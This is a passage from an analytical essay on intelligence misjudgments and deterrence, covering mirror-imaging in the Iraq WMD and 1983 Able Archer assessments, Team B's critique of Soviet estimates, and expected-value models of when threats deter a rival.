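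The CIA's reviewers, whose account Time has quoted in part, explained how Iraq came to look guilty. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspections proved more intrusive than Iraq had expected. Its leaders apparently panicked, secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, and got rid of the evidence. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. The leadership feared what he would reveal and switched to a policy of disclosure and better co-operation. But Iraq had so often cheated and then retreated when caught that its clumsy attempts at openness looked like more proof of concealment. The reviewers concluded that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate.

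Secretary of State Colin Powell made the same kind of mistake at the United Nations in February 2003. He cited as proof of obstruction an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. According to a Pentagon study described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, Powell and the intelligence agencies had misunderstood the conversation, and the officers were removing traces of old programmes as part of an effort to comply.

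*A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes reviewers who wrote that analysts had concentrated on "what was most important to us", the hunt for weapons, and had thought less about what a "paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect, including its reputation, security and status. An American might well expect a government with nothing to hide to give inspectors full access in order to end ruinous sanctions. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the CIA's adviser on Iraqi weapons judged that ending the sanctions was Saddam's main goal, as long as his regime stayed secure, but that he weighed co-operation against loss of face. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had also worried about letting Iran see how weak Iraq was.

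*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) makes Saddam Hussein's evasions look less strange by describing the choice facing a government that has already cheated. Both new admissions and continued denial made it unlikely that the sanctions would end. Iraq's leaders also had trouble getting their subordinates to carry out their policy. An American official in the same position might have wavered similarly.

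Saddam also made a false assumption about what his rival knew. The journalist Steve Coll told KNPR (2024) that Saddam thought the CIA was omniscient and so must know he had no weapons of mass destruction. He therefore took the accusations as an excuse to overthrow him and saw no reason to co-operate. Washington took his refusal as a sign of guilt.

### Relying on a rival's past

Mirror-imaging does not fully explain these failures, because in at least four of them the analysts also relied on the rival's own record. The Soviet Union had been cautious in earlier crises, Egypt had been waiting for aircraft, India had not tested for 24 years and Iraq had deceived inspectors in the first half of the 1990s. Expecting a government to go on as before is different from projecting American or Israeli thinking onto it. Smith reproduces a CIA list of common errors that separates this "status-quo thinking"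 from mirror-imaging. Country expertise, the usual remedy for mirror-imaging, may make status-quo thinking worse. Someone who has studied a country for twenty years is less likely to assume its leaders think like Americans, but may be slower than others to notice that those leaders have changed their minds.

The cases are also only modest evidence that rivals share basic motives, because safety, status, territory and staying in power can explain almost anything a government does after the fact. A French official in January 2022 could have recognized Putin's wish to control Ukraine as a human motive without knowing how strong it was. The 1962 estimate is better evidence that identifying a motive is not enough to predict what a rival will do, because the analysts recorded the Soviet motive largely correctly in advance and still made the wrong forecast.

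### The forecasts nobody investigates

Governments order inquiries after surprises, not after correct forecasts, so we cannot learn from studies of intelligence failure how often it is right to assume that a rival thinks like us. Suppose an agency makes 200 forecasts. In 160 of them the analysts assume that the rival will reason as they would, and they are wrong 16 times, or 10 per cent. In the other 40 they assume that it reasons differently, and they are wrong 12 times, or 30 per cent. An inquiry into all 28 failures would find mirror-imaging in more than half and might well call it the agency's worst habit, even though the analysts were wrong only a third as often when they assumed the rival reasoned as they did.

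We do not know how often intelligence estimates of foreign governments are wrong. Kent claimed that his office had correctly predicted what foreign leaders would do in "hundreds of cases", at a time when it was producing 50 to 80 estimates a year. He was defending his own record and gave no list, but the claim is plausible, since most governments do nothing startling in most years. The estimate of Iraq's weapons was one of only three that the American agencies jointly produced on Iraq before the war. It led to two official reports of about 500 pages each, while few people noticed the other two estimates, which accurately forecast Iraq's troubles after Saddam, according to The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right*. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission behind one of those reports, also looked at other countries, including Libya and Afghanistan, and found successes as well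 as failures, but a few more cases are not enough to establish an error rate.

Studying failures can also make the people who dissented look wiser than they were. John McCone, the CIA's director in 1962, told a group of senior officials on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk of putting offensive missiles in Cuba. He was right when his own analysts were wrong. But to learn anything about forecasting from this, we would need to know how often he had predicted bold Soviet moves that never came. Smith cites a scholarly study that saw no general lesson in McCone's dissent.

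A fair test would start with a large set of forecasts, including the many predictions that nothing would happen. Before looking at the outcomes, researchers would sort the forecasts by whether the analysts had assumed the rival reasoned as they did, then compare error rates. They would also have to decide how much each kind of error mattered, because an agency that expects peace every year may be right for decades and still leave its country unprepared for an invasion.

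## When did governments go wrong by denying a rival their own fears?

In 1983 and 1984 many American officials did not believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American attack. Like the CIA's analysts in 1962, they assumed that Moscow knew what they knew, in this case that the United States would never start a nuclear war, so they concluded that Soviet talk of fear was a pretence. They dismissed a fear that Americans had felt keenly when Soviet missiles turned up in Cuba. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

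### Operation RYaN

The men who ran the Soviet Union in the early 1980s remembered Germany's surprise attack in June 1941, and they had grounds to worry about another. In *The Soviet "War Scare"*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), a panel of outsiders that advised the White House on intelligence, reconstructed how things may have looked from Moscow. It noted that no Soviet long-range bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and that only about 15 to 18 per cent of missile submarines were normally on patrol or on their way there. In late 1983 NATO was due to start putting American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's actual range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

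In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He ordered the KGB's stations abroad to look for signs of this, in a search that became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, lists some of the signs, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Stations had to report alarming information even when their own officers doubted it, so Moscow could receive a stream of warnings from officers who saw no danger.

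The KGB also built a computer model that compared the two countries' overall strength using some 40,000 pieces of weighted data. It scored the United States at 100. According to the Advisory Board, KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and in grave danger below 40, and by 1984 its score was 45. The analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack once it was far enough ahead, but they could not have learned from this method whether any American president wanted to.

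### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. It was the last in a series called Autumn Forge, for which 19,000 American soldiers had flown to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. Nate Jones describes the exercise in the second part of his collection of declassified records for the National Security Archive (Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*). In the script, an enemy called Orange had invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. On 8 November NATO's commander asked for permission to fire a limited number of nuclear weapons, and the next morning he "fired" them. Orange kept advancing, so NATO "fired" more on 11 November, and the exercise ended.

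NATO held exercises of this kind every year, and this one involved headquarters staff, not armies. But this time the staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

On 5 November Moscow told the KGB's London station that only seven to ten days might pass between a preliminary decision to attack and the order to strike. It asked officers to watch for alerts at bases and new channels of communication. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence, said that Moscow sent urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November. They wrongly reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

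Soviet forces reacted too, putting air units in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, flying more than 36 intelligence missions and moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them, according to Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*. They also suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November. The suspension began before the exercise, which started on 7 November, and may have been connected to the public holiday for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Some accounts say the exercise started on 2 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrects that date using an Air Force report.

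Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Advisory Board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Moscow might fear an attack. If he had advised raising readiness, Soviet observers, who had orders to look for a real alert in the middle of a nuclear exercise, would have seen one.

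### The 1984 assessments

British officials, who had Gordievsky's reports, urged Washington to take the matter seriously. In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". A second estimate in August repeated this in almost the same words.

The analysts had a reasonable alternative explanation. The Soviet Union was campaigning to keep the new missiles out of Western Europe, and frightened European voters would help. It also had an interest in making Reagan look like a warmonger before the November election. Moscow had alerted only selected air units, which the analysts thought showed that it did not expect an attack. But some intelligence officials later told the Advisory Board that a government that feared an attack and did not want to provoke one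 might also have alerted only a few units. In the May estimate, the agencies admitted that they had too little information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind and how they might have read NATO's exercises.

In June the CIA's director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a memorandum that cast doubt on his own agency's view. The Soviet military had stopped helping with the harvest, delayed troop rotations and called up more reservists. The third part of Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) records Casey's argument that a bluff should cost little, whereas these measures were expensive and so gave the Soviet expressions of concern "a dimension of genuineness". This is a good argument against the propaganda theory, but it is less useful for telling fear from ambition. A government planning an attack would also call up reservists, and Casey himself described the measures as signs of "increasing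 aggressiveness". The next day the officials chiefly responsible for the estimate sent him talking points that would have had him back away from the memorandum.

Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. He wondered why, if the fear was real, they had not raised it through diplomats. But Andropov, the Soviet leader, had told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman in June 1983 that war might come through miscalculation. McFarlane's differing accounts are a reason for some caution about his recollections. He told one interviewer that before Able Archer he had thought Soviet anxiety a valid concern and had arranged for Reagan to stay out of the exercise, but he told the Advisory Board that he could not remember hearing anything about it.

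### The 1990 review

The Advisory Board went back over the episode in 1989, interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, and finished its review in February 1990. It believed that Soviet leaders had really feared an American first strike was becoming more likely, and that the 1984 estimates had explained away the evidence of that fear. The board had the advantage of the full account Gordievsky gave after escaping to Britain in 1985. The agencies had already partly changed their minds, but had put their new view in the annex of a secret 1988 estimate that few policymakers would read.

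The board blamed the 1984 mistake partly on the search for a single firm conclusion, which it thought made analysts more likely to fall back on mirror-imaging. It warned against assuming that because Americans knew they would not start a third world war, the next leaders in the Kremlin would know it too. McFarlane's doubts show how this assumption works. He knew that Washington was not planning an attack, and he assumed that Moscow knew it too. He therefore reasoned that Moscow could not be afraid, and that if it claimed to be, it must want something, such as a split in NATO.

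The error is a mistaken belief in the second step. Heuer's advice not to suppose that foreigners think like Americans would have helped there, but an analyst could easily have misapplied it to emotions and decided that Soviet leaders did not feel fear as Americans would. A better question would have been how Americans would feel if they expected hostile missiles eight minutes from Washington and did not know the intentions of the people who controlled them.

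As a remedy, the board also proposed that the most important estimates set out each plausible explanation, its rough probability, and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put the chance that Soviet fear was real at only 10 per cent. Suppose also that toning down some exercises would do 1 unit of harm if the fear was not real, and that ignoring a real fear would do *L* units. Treating the fear as real is then the better policy if 0.1 × *L* is greater than 0.9 × 1, that is, if ignoring a real fear would do more than nine times as much harm. Since that harm might be a nuclear war, the condition is not difficult to meet.

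Jervis used similar reasoning to explain why a cautious government might prefer to be too suspicious. In 1983 that reasoning favoured the opposite policy, because the greatest danger was frightening a rival whose doctrine was to strike first if it expected an attack. But this conclusion holds only if the precautions require little sacrifice. If Moscow had been feigning fear, cancelling the Pershings to calm it would have given the Soviets what they were campaigning for.

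### What Moscow got wrong

Soviet leaders made the same mistake about their own reputation. When they sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979, the strength of the American reaction surprised them. The Advisory Board reports that they had apparently expected Washington to accept their security concerns as legitimate. They had also been deploying SS-20 missiles that could hit any city in Western Europe, and NATO responded by ordering the Pershings and a larger number of cruise missiles. Soviet leaders believed the SS-20s gave no one reason for alarm, so they may have seen NATO's response as another step towards an American first strike.

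The Soviets seem to have projected their own war plans onto the Americans. Soviet doctrine held that the side that struck first with nuclear weapons would have an overwhelming advantage, and in 1968 the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia. A Soviet officer who watched NATO rehearse a nuclear war might naturally wonder whether the rehearsal was cover for a real attack. Deep in the May 1984 estimate, American analysts conceded that Moscow might be attributing to Washington its own belief in "the virtues of surprise, striking first, and masking hostile initiatives in exercises". Both governments were mirror-imaging, which made Washington too calm and Moscow too alarmed.

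The Soviet fears had some basis. The United States was building missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and in March 1983 Reagan announced plans for a defence that might stop any that survived. Miles thinks there was good reason to see American programmes as designed to fight and win a nuclear war.

### How close was war?

Miles nevertheless argues that nobody in the Soviet leadership thought an attack was coming in November 1983. Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny have also rejected the idea that the two sides came close to war. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the basic decisions about RYaN had not yet been made, and the Warsaw Pact services did not settle their final list of 292 indicators until 1986. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence accurately described Able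 Archer as an exercise. A spy working for East Germany inside NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed only domestic business when it next met on 15 November, though it had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Andropov was too ill to attend, but his bodyguards said no advisers rushed to his bedside. By Miles's account, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as NATO's script reached the use of nuclear weapons. He also cites the night of 26 September, when Soviet satellites indicated incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the report as a false alarm, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement.

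Those who think the danger was real rely mainly on Gordievsky and on what Western intelligence observed. Nobody has produced the telegrams of 8 or 9 November, and KGB officers in Washington did not recall seeing them. The observed helicopter flights carrying nuclear weapons to their units are harder to dismiss, but they do not show what anyone in Moscow intended. The sceptics' evidence comes largely from Moscow's allies and from the memories of former officials, since the KGB's archives remain closed. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a leading member of the General Staff at the time, told an interviewer that he did not remember an exercise called Able Archer. Jones points out that Soviet officers knew it as part of Autumn Forge, which Akhromeyev did remember and considered one of the most dangerous exercises. Akhromeyev told the same interviewer that he had felt no immediate threat of war, but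 had thought in 1983 that the United States might start one.

Akhromeyev's two statements are compatible, and they fit much of the other evidence. The Soviet leaders could have feared that growing American strength would one day lead to an attack without expecting one that week. Andropov had been milder in July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB. According to a record that Miles cites, he told the East German security chief that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one, and meant to win by gaining such superiority that they would not have to fight. The case that Moscow nearly launched a pre-emptive strike is weak. If Miles is right, the 1984 estimates were correct that Soviet leaders expected no imminent conflict. McFarlane's reason for doubting the Soviet leaders' fear would still have been bad, because it would have led him to the same conclusion however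 frightened they were.

Joseph Torigian, who studies Soviet and Chinese politics, largely accepts Miles's case. In *Article Review 1024* (Torigian, 2021), he suggests that Petrov's false alarm may be better evidence than Able Archer of how stable the nuclear standoff was. He also argues that the scare may have mattered most for its effect on Reagan, which did not depend on whether war had been close.

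### Reagan's change of view

A week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody there intended to attack them. He added, "What the h--l have they got that anyone would want." He now believed they were afraid, but he still thought the fear absurd, much as Kennedy had twenty years earlier.

By 14 June 1984 Reagan was less sure. He wrote that Americans had some good reason to believe the Soviets were plotting against them, but "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and he wanted to explore this with the Soviet leader in person. Casey's memorandum came five days later, so it cannot have given him the idea, though he called the events it described "really scary". He also asked his ambassador in Moscow, Arthur Hartman, whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or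 only claimed to for propaganda.

In his memoirs, which Jones quotes, Reagan wrote that many people in his administration had assumed the Russians, like them, considered an American first strike unthinkable. He was surprised to learn that many senior Soviet officials genuinely feared one. He had no intention of being soft on them, but he decided that he needed to talk to them, as he did with Mikhail Gorbachev from 1985.

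### Explaining a rival's acts by its character

One form of attribution bias is explaining other people's acts by their character and one's own by circumstances. NATO governments saw the Pershings as a response to the SS-20s, while many Soviet officials saw them as evidence of the character of the United States.

The same thing happened after the Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials said privately that everything had pointed to a spy plane, and Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and killed 290 people. Reagan called that a terrible tragedy, but said the ship seemed to have taken proper defensive action. The cases differed in that the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. But in 1991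 the political scientist Robert Entman found that American news coverage had treated the first mainly as a moral outrage and the second mainly as a technical problem.

In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave American students essays for or against Fidel Castro's government and asked what the writers thought. Some students learned that the writer had been told which side to take, so the essay was almost no evidence of his opinions. They still rated the writers of pro-Castro essays as more favorable to Castro, at about 44 on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with about 23 for the others. People seem to be less consistent in excusing themselves. Bertram Malle combined 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no average difference between how people explained their own acts and those of others. But people were more likely to blame circumstances for their own bad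 outcomes than for other people's, and governments mostly argue about bad outcomes.

The tendency to explain behaviour by character is stronger in some cultures than in others. Joan Miller asked people in Chicago and in Mysore, India, to explain things their acquaintances had done, and reported in 1984 that American adults referred more to personality and Hindu adults more to the situation. Eight-year-olds in the two places differed little, which suggests that people learn the habit. In 1994 Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared an English-language and a Chinese-language newspaper's coverage of two mass shootings in the United States, one by a Chinese student and one by an American postal worker. For both killers, the English-language paper wrote more about character and the Chinese-language paper more about circumstances.

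Chinese and Indian officials may be no less likely to misjudge a rival in this way. Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found in 1998 that Koreans made much the same mistake as Americans about assigned essays, though they corrected it more when the experimenters made the writer's lack of choice obvious. In a 1974 study closer to the case of two hostile governments, Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi asked Hindus in southern India to explain good and bad behaviour by other Hindus and by Muslims. The Hindus tended to attribute a fellow Hindu's bad behaviour to circumstances and a Muslim's to character.

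## Does deterrence need a rival with the same values?

A threat can deter a rival that does not share the values of the government making it. Whether it works depends on what the rival's leaders think they would lose and how they see their present position. A smuggler does not share a customs officer's values, but he still wants to stay out of prison. People who attribute a rival's conduct to its character sometimes overlook this and conclude that threats will not work on it, because its leaders do not care about the things that would restrain a decent government.

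### What a threat has to change

The simple condition for deterrence given earlier, that *p* × *C* must be greater than *G*, assumes that the northern government would keep the disputed valley even if the south retaliated, and that it would neither gain nor lose by staying at home. Suppose instead that southern retaliation would also drive the northern army out. Let *q* be the chance that the south carries out its threat, *G* what the north would gain by holding the valley, and *C* what the retaliation would cost it. On average, an attack is then worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qC* to the north. The north holds back if the status quo, meaning the future it expects if it does not attack, is worth more.

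With *q* = 0.2, *G* = 10 and *C* = 100, an attack is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. If the north values the status quo at 0, it does not attack, even though it thinks the south would retaliate only one time in five.

The southern ministers may have got 100 by imagining how they would feel if someone bombed their own cities. If the northern generals expect to be safe in a bunker and care less about the people outside, they may rate the loss at only 20. An attack is then worth 8 − 4, or +4, and the threat fails because the ministers were mirror-imaging. The ministers might still deter the generals by threatening something the generals value more, such as the tank divisions that keep them in power.

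Suppose the generals do put the cost at 100, but are convinced that the south will invade next year and so value the status quo at −15. An attack is still worth −12, which is better than −15, so they attack. The ministers judged the generals' view of the cost correctly but underestimated their fear of invasion.

A threat can work even if the two governments rank their aims differently. The generals do have to value something the south can put at risk, and take that risk into account when they decide. A leader who is certain that God or history has promised him victory may treat *q* as 0 whatever his enemies do. Mao sounded a little like this in 1957, but his caution the next year suggests that he was weighing the risks. The government making the threat needs to know the other side's values, because it has to choose what to threaten.

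### Assured destruction and strategic culture

McNamara's standard of assured destruction was a guess at *C*. By 1968 his department held that being able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack. The threatened damage was so great that it hardly seemed to matter how Soviet leaders ranked their other aims. Once both countries had forces that could survive a first strike, each could inflict this damage on the other, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, which is sharply critical of McNamara, says he hoped Soviet leaders would accept the stalemate and turn to raising living standards. Moscow did agree to limit missile defences in the ABM Treaty of 1972. But by then it had more long-range missiles than the United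 States, and much larger ones, and it went on spending heavily on defence against aircraft.

One explanation was that Soviet planners had learned to think about force from a different history. Strategic culture means a country's habits of thought about force, formed by its history and institutions. The strategist Colin Gray wrote of "national styles" in much the same sense. The Strategy Bridge gives an example from arms control talks in the mid-1950s. Soviet officials worried about another German invasion like that of 1941, this time with battlefield nuclear weapons, while the Americans worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor.

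In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a RAND Corporation study, Snyder (1977) applied the idea to American plans for limited nuclear war. These plans relied on both sides choosing their targets and weapons with restraint even after the first nuclear explosions. Snyder argued that such restraint conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, and that Soviet leaders might not show it as Washington expected. He added that the evidence about Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could slowly change, and that leaders in a crisis might respond to the immediate situation regardless of doctrine.

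James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, wanted limited options because he feared that Moscow no longer connected an attack on Western Europe with the American long-range arsenal. A threat to destroy the Soviet Union over such an attack was hard to believe when the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. In the border example, if the north sees only a 5% chance that the south will carry out a threat to inflict a loss of 100, the expected value of attacking is 9.5 − 5, or +4.5. If the threatened loss is only 50 but the north sees a 40% chance that the south will inflict it, the expected value is 6 − 20, or −14.

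After the Cold War, Schlesinger told an interviewer that limited options would have deterred the Soviets because they did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited (Burr and Savranskaya 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Soviet leaders would have expected a small American strike to lead to all-out war, so they would have feared the threat of a small strike as much as the threat of a large one. If so, the beliefs Snyder described made a nuclear war less likely to start but harder to stop.

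### Team B

In 1976 the director of central intelligence let a group of outside experts use the agencies' secret evidence to write a competing estimate of Soviet aims. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the group, known as Team B, which included Paul Nitze. Their task was to judge whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates held. *Intelligence Report of Team B* (U.S. Department of State, 1976) called mirror-imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of the agencies' misunderstanding of those aims.

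Americans generally believed that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and made sense only as a threat. Team B thought the agencies had assumed that Soviet leaders agreed, and had therefore treated deterring a war and preparing to fight one as alternatives. It believed that in Soviet thinking each supported the other, and that Soviet leaders wanted as much superiority as they could get and would be ready to strike first if war looked imminent. Soviet leaders also seemed to Team B to have concluded that a nuclear war "could be fought and won". In the late 1970s Pipes argued that they did not expect mutual suicide and thought the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society" (quoted in Burr and Savranskaya).

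If this was right, Soviet leaders put a much lower value on *C* than McNamara had supposed, and assured destruction might not deter them. Team B warned that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

Mirror-imaging can make a rival look more dangerous, not only less dangerous as Team B's account might suggest. In 1955 American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1957 that it would have 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1961. They had assumed that Moscow would want a bomber fleet like the American one and that Soviet factories could build missiles as fast as American factories. The Strategy Bridge describes how aircraft and satellite reconnaissance gradually revealed a small and primitive force.

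### What Soviet officers said later

Between 1990 and 1994 John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, interviewed retired Soviet generals, missile engineers and party officials. In his 1995 doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, he compared their answers with what Americans had believed at the time. The Pentagon study that Burr and Savranskaya published in 2009 draws on the same interviews, so it is not independent evidence.

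Team B was right that the Soviet Union wanted superiority. General Andrian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff, told Hines that the Soviet Union strove for superiority "just as the U.S." did and had never thought its own vulnerability desirable. Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst, said that Moscow officially adopted the idea of parity only after 1985. But the officers wanted superiority for safety. They thought that the nuclear balance was inherently unstable, because a technical advance could tip it at any time, and that only a lead would protect them.

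Hines also found that the number of Soviet missiles depended heavily on arms industry managers, who wanted to keep their production lines running. At a meeting in July 1969, the country's leaders could not choose between two new long-range missiles, so they put both into production. American analysts who thought the generals had ordered all these weapons for a military purpose were assuming that Soviet procurement worked like America's. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that the industry had so much influence.

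Team B was wrong on the most important point, whether Soviet leaders expected to win. In June 1968 the director of the leading missile research institute showed a defence ministry council, with the minister present, calculations that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In 1972 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took part in an exercise in which an American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of industry. His staff then gave him a button to press for a retaliatory strike. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev was pale, sweating and trembling in the hand, and asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise up to 1990. These reactions indicate that they did not put a low value on *C*.

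Team B had urged the agencies to pay more attention to Soviet military doctrine, which did hold that the Soviet Union could win. Tsygichko told Hines that the country needed to maintain this belief for ideological reasons. Danilevich said that the General Staff never circulated the results of the 1972 study and that later models used altered figures to make the destruction look more bearable. Outsiders in 1976 could hardly have known this. But Hines blames American analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders all agreed. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until his death in 1976, favoured large numbers of missiles and a first strike. In 1969, against his wishes, other leaders had decided to build forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. An analyst who knew only Grechko's views might well have agreed with Pipes.

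Team B was partly right about Soviet plans to strike first. In the 1960s Soviet missiles took hours to fuel and arm, and commanders doubted that they could retaliate effectively, so they planned to fire as soon as they were sure that an American attack was coming. One missile specialist calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The political leaders moved away from this plan in the 1970s, but the military apparently never gave it up completely. The officers' reasons show that a government may plan to strike first because it has little hope of retaliating, even if it expects to gain nothing.

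The interviews support much of what Snyder wrote, including his caveats. Soviet planners rejected the American idea of controlling a nuclear war step by step, and publicly threatened a massive response to any nuclear attack. But the General Staff privately began studying limited strikes in the early 1970s, and by 1982 it had apparently accepted them for a war in Europe. Several officers said the leaders would have decided how to respond to a small American strike on Soviet territory when it happened.

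Hines turned Team B's accusation of mirror-imaging against Team B itself. He thought the analysts who stressed Soviet readiness to fight a nuclear war were the worst mirror-imagers, because they attributed to Moscow the strategy they wanted for Washington. A senior American strategist, whom Hines does not name, admitted that frustration with American policy had influenced how enthusiastically he and others held up the Soviets as an example. This lends some support to the charge that Nitze was mirror-imaging too. But someone can use an enemy's supposed strength to win an argument at home without assuming that the enemy is like himself.

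Retired generals have reasons to make themselves look sensible, and Hines could not check their stories against Soviet archives, which were virtually closed for the years after 1963. He had also taken part in the American dispute in the 1980s. Still, the officers admitted seeking superiority and planning for a pre-emptive strike, admissions they would hardly have made if they had only wanted to look harmless.

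### Threatening a frightened rival

These interviews also make assured destruction look less reassuring. Nearly all the Soviet officials Hines interviewed believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Even the word "deterrence" sounded like a threat to them, because Soviet translators used *ustrashenie* (frightening) for the American policy and the milder *sderzhivanie* (restraint) for Soviet policy.

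Soviet mirror-imaging added to this fear. In the mid-1960s the General Staff set off explosives around missile silos to simulate nuclear ground bursts, and found that a burst less than a kilometre away would very probably disable a missile. It assumed that American scientists had discovered the same thing. Satellite pictures then showed American silos close together and with little protection overhead. The General Staff concluded that the Americans did not expect these missiles to survive an attack and so must intend to use them first. But American planners had not drawn the same conclusions about silos. They relied on air bursts because they wanted damage that a satellite could see.

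The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in the 1980s that fear of this kind can make deterrence fail. In their view, deterrence theory treats a challenger as an opportunist who attacks when he sees an opening. In ten cases where deterrence had failed, from the Fashoda crisis of 1898 to the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, they found that leaders often acted out of need, because they thought their position at home or abroad was becoming intolerable. In 1973 Sadat knew that Israel was stronger and expected to suffer heavy losses, but he thought that doing nothing would be worse, like the northern generals who put the status quo at −15.

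A threat can make matters worse by lowering the value of the status quo. Suppose a nervous northern government values the status quo at −10 and, because of the southern threat, an attack at −12, so it is just deterred. The south then moves more troops to the border, which raises *q* to 0.3 and makes an attack worth 7 − 30, or −23. That alone would make the north even less inclined to attack. But if the troops also convince the north that invasion is near, the value of the status quo may fall to −25, in which case the north will attack.

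Lebow thinks something like this happened before the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration, hoping to make Khrushchev more cautious, let Moscow know it had discovered how few usable long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. By Lebow's account, this made sending missiles to Cuba more attractive, as a quick way to fix the weakness Washington had exposed. At a meeting in 1987, three Soviet officials said that American claims of superiority had added to Soviet fears, though none mentioned the announcement itself. McNamara, who attended, was surprised to hear that Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike.

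Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is another of Lebow's examples. That summer the United States had frozen Japanese assets and cut off oil, and Japan's leaders expected their country to grow weaker every month. The embargo was already in force rather than threatened in response to an attack, so it made the status quo worse for Japan without adding any penalty for going to war.

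Lebow and Stein also argued that leaders who feel they must act persuade themselves that acting will be safe. In 1969 Egypt began a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, expecting to inflict many casualties on Israel without provoking a wider war, but Israel bombed deep inside Egypt. The Egyptians had known Israel was strong, but they seem to have needed to believe that *q* was low.

Defenders of deterrence theory objected that Lebow and Stein had drawn general conclusions about deterrence from studying its failures. Like inquiries into surprise attacks, their ten cases omit the successes, and a threat that works may leave no record. Others thought the threats in some of the ten cases had been too weak or unclear to be a fair test. Some theorists also saw no difficulty in adding a challenger's fears and domestic troubles to the calculation, as the status quo does in the border example.

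Lebow replied that nobody could assemble a complete list of successes either, and that a theory with room for honour, domestic politics and alliances still does not specify how much weight to give each. His second point is a good one, since it is much easier to write −15 in an example than to discover what Sadat feared. But Sadat did weigh gains against losses in 1973, so his decision is not evidence that leaders fail to do so. Egypt's decision in 1969 is better evidence against the theory, because its leaders misjudged the risk so badly that a clearer threat might have made no difference. Lebow also accepted that some attacks were mainly opportunistic, including India's invasion of Pakistan in 1971, and a government facing an opportunist has less reason to worry about frightening its rival.

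### Fitting the threat to the rival

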